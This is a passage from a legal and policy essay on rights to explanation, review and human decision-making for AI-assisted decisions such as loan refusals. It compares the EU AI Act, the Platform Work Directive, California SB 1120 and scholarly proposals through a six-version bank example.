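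The act is unclear about how much influence "on the basis of" requires. Its recital 171 refers to decisions that rest mainly on the output (*überwiegend* in the German version). Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) argue for a lower threshold in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry. They reason that since the SCHUFA ruling, Article 22 of the GDPR has covered scores that a lender draws on strongly. The legislature can't have meant Article 86 to add nothing to that, they argue, so Article 86 should cover any use of AI that by its nature can substantially influence the result.

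This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. The European Parliament first proposed the article in June 2023, six months before the SCHUFA ruling, so the ruling may have made part of it redundant. The choice of reading matters in version 4 of the loan example, where the officer weighs a score against the accounts. The translator gets an explanation on Wendehorst and Dorffner's reading, because the score could have swayed the officer, but on the recital's wording only if the officer based the decision mainly on the score.

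The act also exempts systems that don't materially influence decisions. Wendehorst and Dorffner would let a system's maker rely on this exemption, but not a bank that bought a high-risk system and says it used it only in a harmless way. Otherwise any bank could escape the right just by making this claim, much as New York's employers can decide for themselves that the city's hiring law doesn't cover them.

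An explanation doesn't entitle the translator to a new decision, but it may give them evidence to support a request for one. If the bank writes that the software recommended refusal and an officer confirmed it, the translator knows what to ask next. If an officer approves someone and an automatic fraud filter then blocks them, the article won't help, because the act's credit-scoring category excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

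It is hard to tell when the right begins. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, did not change Article 86, and law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that duties the amendments don't address keep their old dates. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date still given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as credit and employment to 2 December 2027. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Until they apply, Article 86 probably has little effect.

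Even then, many people may wait much longer. The act will cover a high-risk system that was on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but private lenders have no such deadline. This gives the translator's bank an unfortunate incentive to keep its present model, because it would then owe nobody an explanation under Article 86.

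### Work through an app

The most complete set of graded duties is in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive. It protects people who find work through apps, not only drivers and couriers. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) lists translation among the kinds of work the directive covers, so the translator may be better protected against an app than against the bank.

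Workers have a right to an explanation of decisions "taken or supported" by algorithmic systems, and can ask the platform to review them, according to *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive* (2024) by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. Because the right includes "supported" decisions, a platform can't escape the duty by placing an employee between the software and the worker, and nobody has to measure how far the software influenced that employee.

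If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation if it can't. A worker who takes ten days to complain leaves the platform four days to respond. But a decision may be unwise or unkind without infringing anyone's rights, and then the worker gets only a review.

Under the directive, only a human may decide to close a worker's account. Human Rights Watch describes this as a ban on firing by algorithm. According to EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, the employees who oversee the software must have competence, training and authority, including the right to override it. These conditions are close to those for meaningful involvement under the GDPR, and under both it is difficult to tell a real decision from a nominal one.

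For now, most workers can't rely on any of this. The member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had fully done so by then, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). In late November, eight countries including Germany had not published a draft, and France's labour minister had acknowledged that France would be late. The French drivers who complained about Uber in 2020 are still waiting for a national law giving them these rights.

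### Refusing medical treatment in California

California has reserved one kind of decision to people more precisely. Its Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software may not refuse, delay or reduce care for lack of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

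The law restricts only decisions against the patient, so an insurer can still let software approve claims. This is sensible because few patients want to contest an approval, and doctors can focus on the cases in which someone has something to lose.

The law also specifies what the doctor must consider, so it doesn't rely on the signature alone. Cigna's doctors, who signed refusals in seconds, could have had full authority to disagree with the software and still have broken a rule like this one. Proving it would take records of the time spent on each case, since the patient sees only the refusal. If a test is cheap, the insurer may pay for it, as Cigna once did, because a careful refusal would cost more.

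A similar rule for lending would affect version 3, in which the officer reads an AI summary. If the bank could refuse a loan only after an officer had considered the applicant's own papers, reading the summary would not be enough, and the officer might find the missing contract.

### The six refusals under graded duties

Suppose the bank owed all four duties and anyone entitled to an explanation could also ask for a review. The last column shows what would happen if loans were on the list of decisions that only a person may make, and that person had to consider the applicant's papers.

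| Version | Notice | Explanation and review | If only a person may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No AI | No | No | Lawful if the officer reads the file |
| 2. Chatbot explains a rule | Only if general advice is "material" | Probably not | Lawful |
| 3. AI summary | Yes | If a summary counts as a basis | Unlawful unless the officer also reads the file |
| 4. Score among other papers | Yes | Yes, unless the score must be the main basis | Lawful |
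| 5. Software recommends, officer signs | Yes | Yes | Unlawful if the signature is only nominal |
| 6. Automatic refusal | Yes | Yes | Unlawful |

The largest gain over Article 22 is in version 4 and the careful form of version 5, where the translator can get a review even though an officer really considered the file. Version 2 remains a problem because the chatbot's mistake determines the outcome even though the chatbot never dealt with the case.

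### More lines instead of one

The obvious objection is that grading requires the law to draw several lines instead of one. Courts would still have to define all three triggers, one at each step: what counts as a material use, what makes an output a basis for a decision, and when a person has made a decision and not merely signed it.

Article 86 sets many conditions for getting an explanation, which doesn't by itself change the bank's decision. The AI system must be on the high-risk list and not fall under the exemption for minor influence. The bank must have based its decision on the system's output. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the translator, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right doesn't apply if another EU law already provides the same explanation or if a law makes an exception.

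Still, a mistake about one of several lines usually does less harm than a mistake about the only one. If a court wrongly finds that the score in version 4 was not a basis for the refusal, the translator loses the explanation and the review but still knows that the bank used a score. Under Article 22, if a court wrongly finds that the officer's part was meaningful, the translator can lose every protection the article gives. The bank also gains less by arranging its procedures to fall just below a line if a lesser duty still applies there.

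That advantage disappears if the steps are far apart. A law that gave everyone notice but hardly anyone a review would have the same steep drop in protection as Article 22, with only a notice added. The directive avoids this by using the same words, "taken or supported", to define when both the explanation and the review apply.

### A right to a good decision

Several American legal scholars would focus instead on the quality of the decision. Huq rejects the usual justifications for a right to a human decision and proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision that people could enforce in court. Returning decisions to people can make them worse. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, abandoned a highly effective program for identifying defective water pipes. People went back to choosing the pipes and found defective ones at a far lower rate.

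In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Cary Coglianese supports Huq's conclusion and argues that whichever decides better, person or machine, should decide, based on testing and regular audits. Coglianese thinks the public may one day claim a right to a machine decision instead, and cites eBay as evidence that people can come to like automation. Its fully automated system for resolving disputes apparently works so well that customers who have used it are more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. That comparison is weak, since frequent traders have more disputes and would return more often anyway.

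The most radical version comes from Lobel (2024) in *Automation Rights*. Lobel notes that legislators insist on human involvement most strongly where the stakes are highest, and argues that this is backwards if AI performs better than people. In that case, Lobel argues, there should be a right to demand AI and a duty to use it, and the law should sometimes prohibit people from intervening. Aviation already has a rule of this kind. Aircraft may fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying.

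Lobel would compare people and machines on six points: current performance, access at scale, opacity, how easily failures are detected, prospects for improvement, and liability. This is a fair answer to critics who count a program's mistakes but not those of the people it replaces. But the comparison has to be made for each task. In the Wisconsin bail trial, the formula alone would have done worse than the judge, so a duty to automate would have harmed defendants there.

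### What calibration leaves out

In statistics, a score is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted outcome happens, so 11 per cent of the applicants who score 11 per cent should fail to repay. Huq uses the word more broadly, to include due process, privacy and equality, but the statistical meaning is enough to show how little such a right might do for the translator.

Suppose 1,000 applicants at the bank score 11 per cent. Of these, 900 are employees, and 108 of them (12 per cent) would fail to repay. The other 100 are self-employed, and 2 of them would fail to repay. That makes 110 in total, so the score is perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole. Yet the bank refuses all 100 self-employed applicants, even though their real risk is 2 per cent and the bank's limit is 8.

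An auditor could find this by checking the self-employed separately, but would have to think of it first. Discrimination law might prompt a check by sex or ethnic origin, but is less likely to prompt one by type of employment. The bank would also have to lend to a random sample of the people it now refuses to get the necessary data.

Even if better data made the score calibrated for every group the auditor could think of, 89 of every 100 people refused at a score of 11 per cent would have repaid their loans. The translator could be one of the 89 and still have no claim, because calibration is a property of many decisions taken together, and a right to it protects people in general more than any individual.

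The main objection to all these proposals is that judging decisions by accuracy leaves out reasons and dignity. This objection matters more for some decisions than others. Passengers on two aircraft passing each other all want to avoid a collision, and none of them needs reasons for the autopilot's altitude. Decisions about water pipes don't call for a hearing either. But a refused applicant has lost something and may want to know why, to respond, or to hear the decision from someone who takes responsibility for it.

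Lobel's best example of a legal decision to automate has no loser of this kind. Many Americans with criminal records are entitled to have them cleared but must apply for it, and the legal scholar Colleen Chien proposes that the state clear them automatically. This would spare people an application they often can't manage, and few of them would ask for an official to consider their case personally first. As in California's insurance law, the argument for a human decision is much weaker when the answer is yes.

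Lobel also rejects a general right to know that AI made a decision. Rejecting it would remove even the lowest of the graded duties. This seems a mistake on Lobel's own terms, because people who don't know that software decided can't compare it with a person or report the failures that an honest comparison has to include.

### A right to contest

The law could also avoid the question of who decided by letting people challenge the result. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that American law should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, in addition to general regulation of the technology. They classify such rights along two dimensions, from precise rules to open standards, and from rights that only guarantee a procedure to rights that also settle what the person is entitled to.

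At the bank, a precise procedural rule might require an answer to every objection within 30 days. An open standard might require a "fair" reconsideration. Neither would determine what should happen if the translator is right about the contract. A substantive right would, for example by requiring the bank to count documented income from a two-year contract. Without such a right, the bank could meet every deadline and still give the same answer.

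People disagree about whether a person has to hear the challenge. Levitina thinks that another layer of automation can't logically be the final judge of an automated decision. Judging by eBay's system, software can settle some disputes to people's satisfaction, at least where the sums are small and both sides want to go on trading. But if software hears the challenge, the right to contest no longer guarantees any human contact, and someone who objects to being judged by a machine is judged by one again.

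A right to contest also leaves the work of challenging a refusal to the person who was refused. Even the doctor who appealed against Cigna won only after an outside review, and most patients know less about medicine. The right can also create inequality if one group contests more often than another. Suppose the bank wrongly refuses 500 well-off applicants and 500 poorer ones. If 20 per cent of the well-off and 4 per cent of the poorer applicants contest, and reviewers correct four out of five of the refusals they review, then 80 well-off applicants and 16 poorer ones get their loans.

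The bank could reduce this inequality by using each successful challenge to correct similar mistakes. If the translator shows that the summary tool drops contracts that start in the future, the bank could search its other refusals for the same fault and reopen the affected cases without waiting for complaints. Collective rights also help, because a courier who would never write an appeal may benefit from an objection by workers' representatives. The Platform Work Directive requires companies to inform and consult these representatives before introducing or substantially changing their automated systems.

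### Regulating the person and the program together

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, think lawmakers have been too quick to add a person to the process at all. They call the mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A legislator sees that software lacks judgment and people have it, and assumes that a person and a program together will have the strengths of both. But the combination creates problems that neither had alone, such as the person deferring to the program.

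They advise deciding what the person is for, and they distinguish nine kinds of role, including correcting errors, justifying the decision, protecting dignity, taking responsibility, slowing the process down, and keeping a human in a job. They don't conclude that people should stay out. Price expects medical AI to do a great deal of good and doubts that doctors will always improve it, while Crootof expects autonomous weapons to make terrible mistakes, so the three could hardly agree on a general preference for or against human involvement.

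These roles need different working conditions. An officer whose job is to correct errors needs the original file and perhaps a chance to review it before seeing the score. An officer whose job is to protect the translator's dignity needs time for a conversation. In version 5, the bank gives the officer a recommendation and a space for a signature, which suits only the role of taking the blame. A law that merely requires "human involvement" doesn't reveal this mismatch, because it doesn't specify the officer's role. Crootof and colleagues point to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, where regulators have had to consider the equipment, the people operating it and the organisation around them as one system.

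In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies require, so the policies make flawed software look safer than it is. Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to examine and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

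This would require the bank to show beforehand, perhaps with planted errors, that its officers catch a reasonable share of the software's mistakes, rather than leave the translator to try to prove afterwards that the officer paid no attention. If the officers didn't catch enough, the bank could not use version 5 as a safeguarded process. But such evidence goes out of date. A bank that replaces its model twice a year would need to repeat the tests, and officers may become less attentive once the tests are over.

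Adam-Prassl draws the broadest conclusion, that the right to a human decision has failed at every purpose from accuracy to dignity. This is a little harsh, since Uber's drivers did get an explanation under Article 22, which also led to a very large fine. But those results came years after the drivers had lost their accounts, and neither gave them any say in how the software worked. Instead of a general right to a human in the loop, the law should protect people's agency by involving them before, after and above the loop. At the bank, people could help decide beforehand whether the model should assess self-employed applicants at all, contest a refusal afterwards, and supervise the bank's lending as a whole.

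### The six refusals when it doesn't matter who decided

These proposals ask different questions of the same six refusals, and the answers don't follow the order from no AI to full automation.

| Proposal | Question for the bank | Versions at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Well-calibrated machine decision | Are the scores accurate and fair? | 4, 5 and 6, if the model is poor |
| Better decision | Does another method make fewer mistakes? | Any, including 1 |
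| Automation rights | Would the software do better alone? | 1 to 5, if it would |
| Right to contest | Can the translator get a mistake corrected? | Any without a working challenge |
| Evidence for oversight | Do officers catch the software's mistakes? | 5 above all, also 3 and 4 |
| Involvement before, after and above the loop | Can people shape, challenge and supervise the system? | Any, but 6 can pass |

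Version 2 is easier to handle under a right to a better decision than under any of the three triggers. The chatbot's mistake about short contracts makes the decision worse, so it counts against the bank, and the translator could contest it in the same way as a colleague's mistake. Version 1 also comes under scrutiny for the first time, because the right doesn't exempt an officer who turns down every freelancer without help from AI.

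Most of these proposals still depend on who or what made the decision. Huq's right concerns machine decisions, Kaminski and Urban's concerns AI decisions, and Green's covers algorithms with human oversight. If the bank replies that its officer made the decision and only glanced at the score, somebody has to determine whether the translator has the right at all. Only a right that applies to every important decision, whoever makes it, avoids this. It would cover the bank's 10,000 refusals a year and also those of a small lender with six officers and no software, which is a heavy burden to impose to avoid defining AI influence.
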